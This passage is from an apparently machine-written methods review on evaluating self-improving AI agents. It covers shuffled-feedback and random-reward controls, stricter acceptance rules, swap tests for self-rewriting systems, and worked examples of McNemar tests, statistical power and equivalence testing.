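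Another option is to shuffle the feedback, so that the model still proposes real changes but receives results that belong to other versions. This tests whether the loop learns from its results. It does not isolate selection luck, because the model can still propose useful changes from general knowledge. Evaluators therefore need to compare runs with real and shuffled feedback on held-out tasks.

*MetaShare* (2026) uses a careful version of this control. A model that improves agents reads records of earlier modifications, including ones that failed. The control shuffles the descriptions of the failed modifications among their records. Each description is still of a real modification, so the prompt has the same number of entries and the same kind of text, but the descriptions no longer match their records.

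Shuffling can also show whether feedback affects what a model does next. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) tested this with a language model that adjusted neural operators, which are neural networks often used to approximate physical simulations. The study shuffled the scores among the model's past attempts and measured how much its next proposal changed. As a control, it rewrote every score in scientific notation without changing its value. This altered more characters in the prompt than shuffling did, but changed the proposals no more than running the same prompt again. Shuffling changed them clearly more, so the model was using the scores. This doesn't show that it used them well, which would require measuring whether the next proposal was better.

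Shuffled feedback may be harmful as well as uninformative. *ReplayLens* (2026) tested a component that uses recorded outcomes to learn what to store. When the researchers shuffled the outcome labels within each block of training data, the component's effect on held-out utility changed sign in all five repeats. As with placebo memories, researchers could measure this harm by including an arm with no feedback.

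### Fresh tasks and stricter acceptance rules

The simplest remedy is to score the final version on tasks that weren't used to build or choose it. In a null loop, the expected gain on such tasks is zero. The remedy fails if researchers then choose among versions by their scores on these tasks, because that brings back the winner's curse.

Fresh tasks also don't correct a biased grader. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a model's own judge approved 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. The same judge could be just as lenient on new tasks.

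A loop can also require stronger evidence before accepting a change. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called REUSE, which compares the new version with the current one on their discordant pairs. The rule accepts the new version only if that version wins so many of these pairs that luck is a very unlikely explanation.

The significance threshold has to become stricter as the loop continues, because a 5% chance of error on each proposal adds up to many errors over hundreds of proposals. Dividing the 5% among all the planned comparisons would fix this if the proposals were independent of the test tasks, but later proposals depend on earlier results from the same tasks. REUSE therefore returns only its decision to accept or reject each change to the loop, and divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of decisions.

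For example, suppose the permitted error for the whole run is 5%, half of it is allotted to this test, and each round has one proposal. With 20 discordant pairs, a new version must win 16 in the first round. If the loop has accepted nothing by the tenth round, a new version must then win 19. Even 16 wins out of 20 is a 12-point lead on a 100-task benchmark, so the rule would reject many real but modest improvements.

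Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a loop in which a small language model proposed changes to a program that classifies types of forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. The table covers 30 runs that used 2,000 examples for selection. A change counts as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out examples.

| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted per run | False changes in all 30 runs | Final improvement on held-out examples | Amount by which the selection score overstated it |
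|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Separate test of each proposal at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points | 0.31 points |
| 5% divided equally among all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

When the loop accepted the highest-scoring change, almost a fifth of the accepted changes were false improvements. The final program was still as good as the one REUSE produced, and its selection score overstated the improvement by less than half a point. Selection luck had little effect on the final program because there was a lot of real improvement to find and 2,000 examples to find it with. It had a much larger effect on any count of the improvements the loop had made. Agent benchmarks with a hundred tasks are noisier, so these results may not apply to them.

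In the conversation-memory loops, Fang and colleagues found that 50% to 96% of accepted changes moved the score by less than two standard deviations of the re-evaluation noise. Some of these changes may have been real improvements, but a single evaluation can't show which. Noise also affects which changes the model proposes. When the researchers reran MemPro's starting versions unchanged, about a third of the failures became successes, so the model's changes were partly aimed at faults that did not exist.

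A modified version of MemPro then identified recurring failures, narrowed changes that broke other questions, and accepted a change only if its lasting repairs outnumbered the questions it broke. Held-out accuracy rose by about 3 to 5 points and varied much less between runs. Here, allowing for noise seems to have improved the system itself as well as the measurement.

### How early luck compounds

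Luck can affect a self-improving agent even if nobody selects among its versions. The agent may write a note based on a lucky or unlucky result on one task, then act on that note for the rest of the run.

In the web-browsing study by Ye and colleagues, some tasks asked for travel times or distances, but the map website did not always load. The agent sometimes estimated the distance from coordinates instead, using the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. In one task, it had to say whether Duquesne University was within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh Airport. The estimate led to the correct answer, "yes", and the agent stored the method as a useful fallback. The earlier in a run this method entered memory, the more often the agent retrieved it later.

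An agent can also store lessons from bad luck. In one case, the agent correctly answered that spending on a certain date was $0.00, but the grader expected "0" and marked it wrong. The agent then stored advice to look for purchases under other accounts.

An invented example shows how this increases the variation between runs. With 100 tasks and a 50% chance of passing each, ordinary luck gives the pass rate a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose the agent learns a good lesson from an early task in half the runs and a bad one in the other half, so that its later pass rate is 55% or 45%. The standard deviation across runs rises to about 7 points. Using 400 tasks would reduce the contribution from ordinary luck to 2.5 points, but the early lesson would still contribute 5. Researchers have to repeat the whole run to average out the lesson's effect.

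Ye and colleagues ran two memory methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, three times each with a GPT-5-mini agent on WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910) and SCUBA (267). The benchmarks cover 12 domains, which gives 24 combinations of method and domain. The standard deviation across runs was higher with memory than without it in 17 of the 24, and more than 50% higher in 11. On 180 GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

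Three runs are too few to measure variation well. Even if memory had no effect on variation, the standard deviation would appear to rise by more than 50% in about 31% of cases, or roughly 7 of 24. The 11 cases observed are suggestive, but they are not independent because both methods share the same memory-free runs. With other models, variation on WebArena rose in 7 of 12 cases for GPT-OSS-120B and only 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Repeating runs is worthwhile even if memory doesn't increase variation, because the agent without memory also varied by several points in most domains.

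### Shuffling the tasks

Task order can affect what an agent learns. Researchers tend to run benchmark tasks in numerical order. Ye and colleagues plotted the memory-free agent's pass rate along three of these sequences. In two of them, it began around 75% and fell below 40% after about the 150th task. In those two, an agent with memory therefore meets many tasks it can already do before the hard ones, which may give it better lessons to store. Real users' requests won't necessarily go from easy to hard.

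The researchers repeated the experiment with the tasks in two random orders. The table gives average pass rates in percent over three runs:

| Benchmark and model | Method | No memory | Default order | Shuffled order 1 | Shuffled order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, GPT-5-mini | ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| WebArena, GPT-5-mini | Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
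| VisualWebArena, GPT-5-mini | ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |
| VisualWebArena, GPT-5-mini | Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| WebArena, GPT-OSS-120B | ReasoningBank | 40.6 | 40.5 | 37.0 | Not tested |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | ReasoningBank | 49.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | Not tested |

ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain on WebArena with GPT-5-mini was not statistically significant at the 5% level. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 23% of the time (p = 0.23). After three more runs of each arm, the gain was 1.4 points and still not significant (p = 0.07). The average loss of 4.5 points after shuffling is larger and appears in both orders.

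However, ReasoningBank did slightly better in the shuffled orders on VisualWebArena, and the drop on WebArena was smaller with the other two models. Two random orders are also a small sample.

The study gives one memory-free score for each benchmark and compares the results from every task order with it. This is fair if each website returns to its original state after every task. If one task can leave a changed customer order or forum post for the next, shuffling could lower the memory-free score as well. Running the memory-free agent in each shuffled order would check this cheaply, at about $25 for all 812 WebArena tasks.

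Part of the harm seems to come from lessons that don't suit the environment. The agent could act only through a browser, but the model that wrote its notes lacked this information and often recommended programming interfaces the agent could not use. Ye and colleagues gave the note-writing model the grading criteria, error messages from the websites and clearer instructions. ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled task order and by 1.1 points in the other, but in both orders it still scored below the agent without memory.

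### How often studies use these checks

Chen and colleagues' census of 90 studies shows how often researchers protect against selection and luck. They searched for papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant and recorded what each one reported. A human coded a random sample without seeing the codes from the AI-assisted first pass, and another reader settled the disagreements. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how well the human and the first pass agreed. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

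| What the study reports | All 90 studies | Human-checked sample of 29 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on tasks not used for any selection | 60% | 41% | 0.36 |
| Independent evaluation of two or more full runs | 22% | 14% | 0.87 |
| A comparison with a matched budget | 37% | 34% | 0.25 |
| A null control | 19% | 28% | 0.33 |
| An acceptance rule that allows for noise | 19% | 14% | 0.14 |

The figure for repeated runs is the most reliable, since the two codings nearly always agreed on it. Agreement on the other four was weak. Across all the items coded, the other reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 disagreements. The 60% for separate test tasks is probably too high. Some papers in the sample mention recursive self-improvement only as a motivation, but the figure is just 45% even among the 22 that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving.

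Of the 90 studies, 14 also used their evaluation tasks for some selection, for example to choose which version to report, and 66 reported only one run of the loop or did not say how many they ran. In 64 studies, readers cannot check whether a gain is inflated by comparing the scores that guided the loop with an independent evaluation. Of the 26 studies that allow this comparison, 22 reported at least one gain that carried over to the independent evaluation only partly or not at all, although in some cases the gain was from a baseline or a rejected variant.

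## Agents that change their weights or their code

An agent that retrains its own model or rewrites its own program may have no notes for an experimenter to delete or swap, but the control follows the same logic. The experimenter makes an equally large change without the information that supposedly made the original change useful. For weights, the experimenter runs the same number of training updates on signals that carry no information about success. For code, the experimenter gives the same budget to a process that lacks the step credited with the improvement.

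### Training on random rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to train models on mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely. An agent can learn from its own attempts in the same way, using a test suite to check them.

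A negative control for this method assigns the rewards by coin toss. The model works on the same questions and gets the same number of updates, but the rewards contain no information about which answers were right.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model. It solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, before training. The table shows how much it gained under different rewards:

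| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points, about a quarter of the 29.1-point gain.

The result did not hold for other model families. Random and wrong rewards barely improved Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models or made them worse. The result also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A researcher therefore can't assume the effect will be the same size as in another paper, and has to run the control on the same model and tasks.

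### Why random rewards can raise a score

Shao and colleagues argue that training amplified the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python, although it had no way to run code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. When the researchers made the untrained model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python, its score rose by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

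Shao and colleagues attribute the amplification to clipping, a training rule that limits how much one round of updates can change each token's probability. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reasoning or Memorization* with a 20% limit and a token that starts at a probability of 0.85. If the probability falls below 0.68, clipping blocks further decreases but still allows increases. The corresponding upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks an increase. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, and performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

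Another 2025 paper, *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disputes this. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), it argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that random rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family. It proposes model strength as the explanation instead, because random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers when a model is usually right.

Wu and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's original training data. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced any. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated arithmetic problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards made training unstable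 and gave no reliable gain. The comparison was imperfect because the correct rewards varied with how close an answer was and the random ones were only 0 or 1.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards sometimes produced large gains on synthetic arithmetic problems. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main training and another from slightly later, after some more specialised training. Each version generated a set of answers. They then trained both versions on each set with identical random rewards, 16 times.

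| Answers written by | Version trained | Starting score | Average gain | Highest final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers can't fully explain the gain either, and something about the model being trained also matters. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, some runs improved a lot, the best from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

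*Checking the Checkers* calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Experimenters can use the control without settling that question, but Mao and colleagues' results show the risk of running the control only once. When the later version trained on the earlier version's answers, the average gain was 4.5 points and the largest was 66.5, so a single run could have made random rewards look useless or highly effective.

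Researchers also dispute the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the untrained scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results. According to Graphcore's summary of *Spurious Rewards*, the untrained Qwen model should have scored about 64.3%, not 49.4%. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the markers that lay out a conversation, sharply lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from the model adapting to the template.

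With a baseline of 64.3%, random rewards would have added about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14. The gap between them would still be 7.7 points, because the untrained score cancels out when the two trained models are compared. A random-reward arm therefore controls for errors in the baseline as well as the side effects of training.

### A placebo adapter

Random rewards are a suitable control for reinforcement learning, but some agents train directly on written examples of past failures. In *Form, Not Content?* (July 2026), İşcan built a placebo for this kind of training. The paper tested changes to the weights on the same 40 hard programming cases as its test of prompts, described earlier.

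İşcan trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The experiment went as follows:

1. İşcan collected 1,964 training examples from 236 other cases. Each example contained a task, a program that had failed it and information about the errors.
2. For the placebo, İşcan reassigned the error information so that none of it stayed with its own task. The placebo set had the same number of examples, the same layout and the same mix of error types.
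3. Both adapters went through the same training, with 491 update steps each.
4. A 1.5-billion-parameter model made four attempts at each of the 40 cases with the real adapter, with the placebo adapter and with no adapter. The first two attempts had only the task. If both failed, the prompts for the other two included the previous failed program and its real errors.
5. A case counted as solved if any of the four programs passed the public tests.

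The model solved 8 cases with the real adapter, 8 with no adapter and 10 with the placebo. The real adapter therefore failed the test İşcan had set in advance, which required at least four more solved cases than in either of the other two conditions.

The experiment found no benefit, but this is only weak evidence that there was none. The real and placebo adapters gave different results on only four cases, and the placebo won three of them. Even if the real adapter had won all four, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time. İşcan explicitly does not claim that the two adapters are equivalent. The success measure also left out the hidden tests, because İşcan planned to use them only if the first result was positive.

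İşcan checked that the adapter affected the model. With the same random seed, the model's output changed when the adapter was on and returned exactly to the original when it was off. This rules out the problem that spoiled Son and colleagues' early memory experiments, where the switch had no effect, but it does not show that so little training could teach the model anything useful. Another adapter, trained on the same tasks with correct programs, could have served as a positive control.

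The model may have learned something from the placebo, just as an agent may learn from real notes from the wrong tasks, because mismatched examples still show what failing programs and error reports look like. Comparing the two adapters therefore tests only whether matching errors to tasks helps.

### Three controls for changes to code

When an agent rewrites its own code, two things might improve: its ability to do tasks and the improvement procedure, which reads past results and proposes the next change. In some systems this procedure is a separate program, and in others the agent performs it. The controls below help to separate the two kinds of improvement, provided that every arm has a matched budget.

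| Control | What the experimenter compares | What a win for the self-improving system establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | The improved agent with the best of N attempts by the original agent | Changing the agent was a better use of the budget than more attempts | Whether the improvement procedure got better |
| Frozen procedure | A run whose procedure can change with a run whose procedure can't | Letting the procedure change helped over the whole run | Whether a later procedure beats an earlier one from the same start |
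| Swap test | An earlier and a later procedure, each applied to an identical copy of one agent | The later procedure makes better changes to that agent | Whether it would also do so from other starting agents |

Best-of-N sampling applies the memory-free retry to a whole improvement process, and it needs a fair way to pick the best attempt. Evaluators must also choose which budget to match. Chen and colleagues distinguish the cost of using the final agent, the cost of the search that produced it, and the total cost, including failed candidates and human work. Suppose a search costs $5,000 and produces an agent that does as well in one $1 attempt as the original does in three $1 attempts. The new agent saves $2 per task, so the search pays for itself after 2,500 tasks. For fewer tasks, it is cheaper to run the original agent three times.

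The frozen-procedure control keeps the search but stops the procedure from changing. Both runs can start from the same agent, propose the same number of changes and use the same acceptance rule. But after the first few changes, the two runs will usually have produced different agents. If one run then improves faster, the cause may be a better procedure or an agent that is easier to improve.

A swap test removes this ambiguity. The experimenter copies one agent, applies the earlier procedure to one copy and the later procedure to another, and tests the resulting agents on tasks that neither procedure used for selection.

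### Why a rising curve is not enough

Suppose a self-improving system gains 0.1 in one round and 0.8 in a later round. It is tempting to conclude that the procedure has become eight times as effective. Chen and colleagues use a two-state example to show why this doesn't follow. Call the agent at the start of the first of these rounds A and the agent at the start of the later one B. Both score zero on the benchmark. This table compares two explanations of the same run:

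| Starting agent and procedure | Gain if only the starting agent matters | Gain if only the procedure matters | Does an ordinary run measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, earlier procedure | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| A, later procedure | 0.1 | 0.8 | No |
| B, earlier procedure | 0.8 | 0.1 | No |
| B, later procedure | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |

Both explanations predict the same two gains in an ordinary run. If every run applies the earlier procedure to A and the later one to B, repeating the run will not show which explanation is right. Applying the later procedure to A would, because one explanation predicts a gain of 0.1 and the other predicts 0.8.

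Conversely, shrinking gains don't prove that a procedure isn't getting better. They may shrink because the agent is approaching the highest score it can reach.

Matching the starting scores doesn't solve the problem, since A and B both score zero. Mao and colleagues found a real case of this in model training. Two versions of OLMo had the same 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other. The starting agents in a swap test therefore have to be identical, not just equal in score.

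Swap tests are rare. Of the 26 studies in Chen and colleagues' census that claim a better improvement procedure, only 4 ran a swap test with a matched budget. Another 3 started both procedures from the same agent but did not state that the budgets matched. Of the rest, 7 compared a changing procedure with a frozen one, 9 made some other comparison, and 3 made none. The new procedure did better in 22 of the 23 studies with a comparison, but most of those comparisons could not isolate the procedure's effect.

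One of the four is MetaRSI, which revises its own improvement procedure. Its developers copied a released system and improved one copy with the original procedure and the other with the revised one. The original procedure added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2, so the revision added 2.3 points from that starting system. Another is STOP, in which a language model rewrites the program it uses to improve other programs. The rewritten program did better than the original on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A result from one starting agent or model may therefore not hold for others.

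Swap tests can also give the later procedure a head start over the earlier one. Chen and colleagues rejected one candidate because the later procedure carried parts of earlier solutions into the new tasks. They rejected another, from a system called Hyperagents, because the experiment moved the task-solving agent along with the procedure that improves it.

### Two self-rewriting systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the best-known systems of this kind, keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. It uses the agents' performance on software tasks as a proxy for their ability to make further improvements. Its developers ran a frozen-procedure control.

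A win for the full system in that comparison helps someone decide whether to build such a system. But as Chen and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that a later procedure would beat an earlier one from the same starting point. A high coding score doesn't reliably show this either, because later work on self-modifying coding agents found that an agent's own score can differ from how well its descendants do. A swap test would give the original agent and a late one copies of the same agent to rewrite, then compare the results.

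*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score. In an eight-day run, AIDE² proposed 99 changes and accepted seven, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that people at the company had developed over two years scored 0.749.

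Those seven acceptances are weak evidence by themselves, because two more runs of the same protocol accepted two and four proposals, and a null loop with 99 useless proposals would accept about four on average. Chance could also explain the whole rise in the grade if a single grade had a standard deviation of about 0.03.

Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in selection. The final agent beat the starting agent on all four and matched or beat the human-engineered one. Every agent worked under the same limits on each benchmark, so a larger allowance per task does not explain the gains. However, an agent from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four, so the last two accepted rewrites did not help everywhere. The comparison also does not show what another method could have achieved with the same eight-day search budget.

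The main run can't show that the improvement procedure got better, because the procedure never changed. The human-engineered agent proposed every rewrite. The system is recursive only in that each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next. A fixed procedure can produce a long series of real improvements this way.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the procedure separately in an "ignition test". Both arms started with the step-47 agent as the code to improve, but that agent proposed the rewrites in one arm and the human-engineered agent proposed them in the other. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps, and the average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent proposing and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. The step-47 arm got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other arm, but the runs varied so much that they call the result inconclusive.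 They don't claim a better procedure, and their study is not among the 26.

The design is sound, but three runs per arm are too few to detect a modest difference. The grades also came from the benchmark that guided selection, so luck probably inflated them in both arms. The test also compared the step-47 agent with a strong human-built agent instead of the original agent that began the run. Even if the two tied, the step-47 agent may be much better at proposing rewrites than the original. Adding an arm in which the original agent proposes the rewrites would show whether the accepted changes had improved the procedure.

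## A complete design worked through with numbers

In this invented example, a developer claims that a coding agent improves because it recalls what it learned from earlier attempts. The agent solved 80 of 200 tasks (40%) at first and 124 (62%) after a second attempt with memory.

### Splitting the gain

The agent writes a note after each attempt and recalls the best-matching notes when it retries a failed task. The developer adds three control arms. All four arms share the same first attempts, keep the 80 successes and retry each of the 120 failures once.

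| Arm | What the retry prompt adds to the task | Failures fixed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-free retry | Nothing | 24 | 104 (52%) |
| Recall disabled | Nothing, but the agent still writes notes | 24 | 104 (52%) |
| Mismatched memory | Real notes of the same number and length, from tasks that don't match | 20 | 100 (50%) |
| Relevant memory | The notes that the search step selected | 44 | 124 (62%) |

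The 22-point gain then splits as follows:

- another attempt: 80 to 104 tasks, or +12 points;
- added text: 104 to 100 tasks, or −2 points;
- relevant content: 100 to 124 tasks, or +12 points.

Compared with a plain retry, the memory adds 10 points, less than half of the original 22. The recall-disabled arm scores the same as the plain retry, so writing notes doesn't seem to help unless the agent reads them.

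The three parts always add up to 22, but their labels depend on assumptions. If mismatched notes distract the agent more than relevant ones do, the split overstates the effect of relevant content. If the mismatched notes contain general advice that adds 3 points, the added text itself lowers the score by 5 points and the full content of the relevant notes adds 15.

The split also assumes that the effects of memory and a retry are additive. Suppose instead that relevant notes from other tasks would have let the agent solve 58% of the tasks on its first attempt. Memory would then add 18 points before any retry, and a retry would add only 4 more.

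Drug trials make a similar assumption when they subtract the response to a placebo from the response to the drug. Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014) tested this assumption in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, using painful injections in 48 volunteers. They varied what the volunteers received separately from what the volunteers were told, so in one condition people got a local anaesthetic without knowing it. The equivalent of that condition for an agent is an extra arm that gets relevant notes on its first attempt.

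### Testing relevant against mismatched notes

The main comparison is between relevant and mismatched memory, because those arms differ only in how well the notes fit the task. Both arms faced the same 200 tasks, so the developer can compare them task by task:

| | Mismatched memory solved it | Mismatched memory failed |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant memory solved it | 90 | 34 |
| Relevant memory failed | 10 | 66 |

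Of the 44 discordant pairs, relevant memory won 34 and mismatched memory won 10.

McNemar's exact test treats each discordant pair as a coin toss and calculates how often 44 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 34 to 10. With m discordant pairs, of which the losing arm won k, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] / 2ᵐ

For m = 44 and k = 10, p is about 0.0004, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 2,600 experiments.

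The exact test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, tried it in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. At the 5% level, it gave a false positive only about 2% of the time on average. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in those scenarios. In one of their medical examples, a split of 16 to 6 gives p = 0.053 with the exact test and 0.035 with mid-p. An experimenter who saw both results could pick the significant one, so the test has to be chosen before seeing either. The choice doesn't change the conclusion here, since the mid-p value is 0.0002.

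The size of the effect matters as well as the p-value. With b wins for relevant memory, c wins for mismatched memory and n tasks, the difference is (b − c)/n, or 12 points. Its standard error is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √(44 − 2.88) / 200 = 3.2 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the difference is 12 ± 6.3 points, or 5.7 to 18.3. Treating the arms as two unrelated groups of tasks would give 12 ± 10, because the variation between easy and hard tasks would count as noise.

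The 2-point loss from added text is much less certain. Suppose the plain retry and mismatched memory disagree on 24 tasks, with the retry winning 14. The interval then runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 2.8, so the extra text may have no effect. Publishing the discordant counts lets readers see how few episodes a difference rests on. *NeutronGym* (2026), which tests agents on designing scientific instruments, reports them for this reason.

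### How many tasks the experiment needs

Power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. If the arms disagree on a share d of the tasks, the number of tasks needed to detect a difference of δ is roughly

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. With 22% discordant pairs, detecting a 5-point difference takes 7.85 × 0.22 / 0.05², or roughly 690 tasks.

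With only 200 tasks, the experiment has 80% power for differences of about 9 points or more. It would detect a true 5-point gain only about a third of the time, and would then overstate it, because an observed difference has to be at least 6.5 points to be significant.

The number of tasks required depends on how often the arms disagree. If they disagreed on only 8% of tasks, about 250 tasks would be enough to detect a 5-point difference. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes a 3.0-point gain from one method that was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of questions, because the arms in the first comparison rarely disagreed. A small pilot can estimate the disagreement rate d.

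Experimenters should add some margin to the result. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that the exact test had about 3 points less power than the other main versions. It also describes an easy mistake with standard calculators. In one example, the comparison needed 1,028 questions, but three of five common formulas and tools gave 515 when the user applied a familiar correction for paired data.

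### Why whole runs must be repeated

The p-value and interval above assume that the task results are independent. But if the memory keeps growing during the run, a bad note from the 12th task might appear in the prompts for 30 later tasks, and their results would be correlated. The 200 tasks would then provide less evidence than 200 independent tasks.

An evaluation can need many more tasks when the tasks are related. Kotawala compared neighbouring models on a question-answering leaderboard. For one pair, the required number of questions rose from 432 to 13,621 when the calculation accounted for how questions on the same subject tend to favour the same model. When tasks share a memory, every task in a run may be related in this way.

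More tasks in the same run won't solve this, so the developer has to repeat the whole process from an empty memory and treat each run as one observation. Suppose five runs give these differences between relevant and mismatched memory: 12, 3, 19, 7 and 14 points. The average is 11 and the standard deviation is 6.2. For five observations, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 in place of 1.96:

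11 ± 2.78 × 6.2/√5 = 11 ± 7.7 points

The interval runs from 3.3 to 18.7, so the claim still holds, though with less precision than the single run suggested. The first three runs alone would have given an interval of 11 ± 20, although *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats three runs as a workable minimum.

Even three runs can be enough to show that a lead was due to chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led by 0.054, entirely because of a 0.300 lead on one task. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead fell to 0.0035 and the lead on that task disappeared.

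Averaging over runs does not replace having enough tasks, because all five runs use the same 200. The spread between runs also matters because a customer who installs the agent gets only one history of notes, which might add 3 points or 19.

### When "not significant" means "no effect"

A non-significant result may mean that there is no difference, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing to tell these cases apart. In a good experiment, this can show that an effect is too small to matter, though no experiment can show that it is exactly zero.

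The developer first sets an equivalence margin, the smallest difference that would affect a decision. Suppose a gain of less than 5 points would not justify running the memory. The margin is then −5 to +5 points. The developer tests separately whether the data rule out a gain of 5 points or more and a loss of 5 points or more. If each is ruled out at the 5% level, the arms are practically equivalent. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie inside the margin.

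Two comparisons from the worked example, using single-run intervals for simplicity, show the difference:

| Comparison | Discordant pairs | Difference (90% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall disabled against plain retry | 12 to 12 | 0 (−4.0 to +4.0) | Practically equivalent |
| Mismatched memory against plain retry | 10 to 14 | −2 (−6.0 to +2.0) | Undecided |

Neither difference is significant, but only one comparison rules out an effect of 5 points. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) points out that a difference can also be significant and practically equivalent to zero. For example, a very large experiment might show that memory adds between 1 and 3 points.

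Showing equivalence usually takes more data than detecting a difference of the same size. If two arms disagree on 12% of tasks, 200 tasks give only about a 30% chance of establishing equivalence even when the true difference is zero, so the result for the recall-disabled arm was partly luck. The developer would need about 410 tasks for an 80% chance.

Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026) had this problem with a real agent in *When Skills Don't Help*. They re-analysed 180 runs on 15 hacking challenges and found that the fullest set of written guidance raised the pass rate by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from −6.8 to +24.6. They write that the benefit of skills "collapses" in this field, but they explicitly decline to claim that the effect is zero. The interval includes the 16.2-point average benefit they cite from other fields, so the guidance may have helped as much as usual.

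A stated bound also needs checking against the scores. Verma reported that solved examples from other tasks had no significant effect on small coding models, "bounded to ±3.5 points". But the examples lowered the smallest model's score by 2.4 points. If the interval around −2.4 is roughly symmetrical and includes zero, it must extend to about −4.8, so a loss of 4 points, which exceeds the stated bound, remains possible.

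### Adding unrelated tasks

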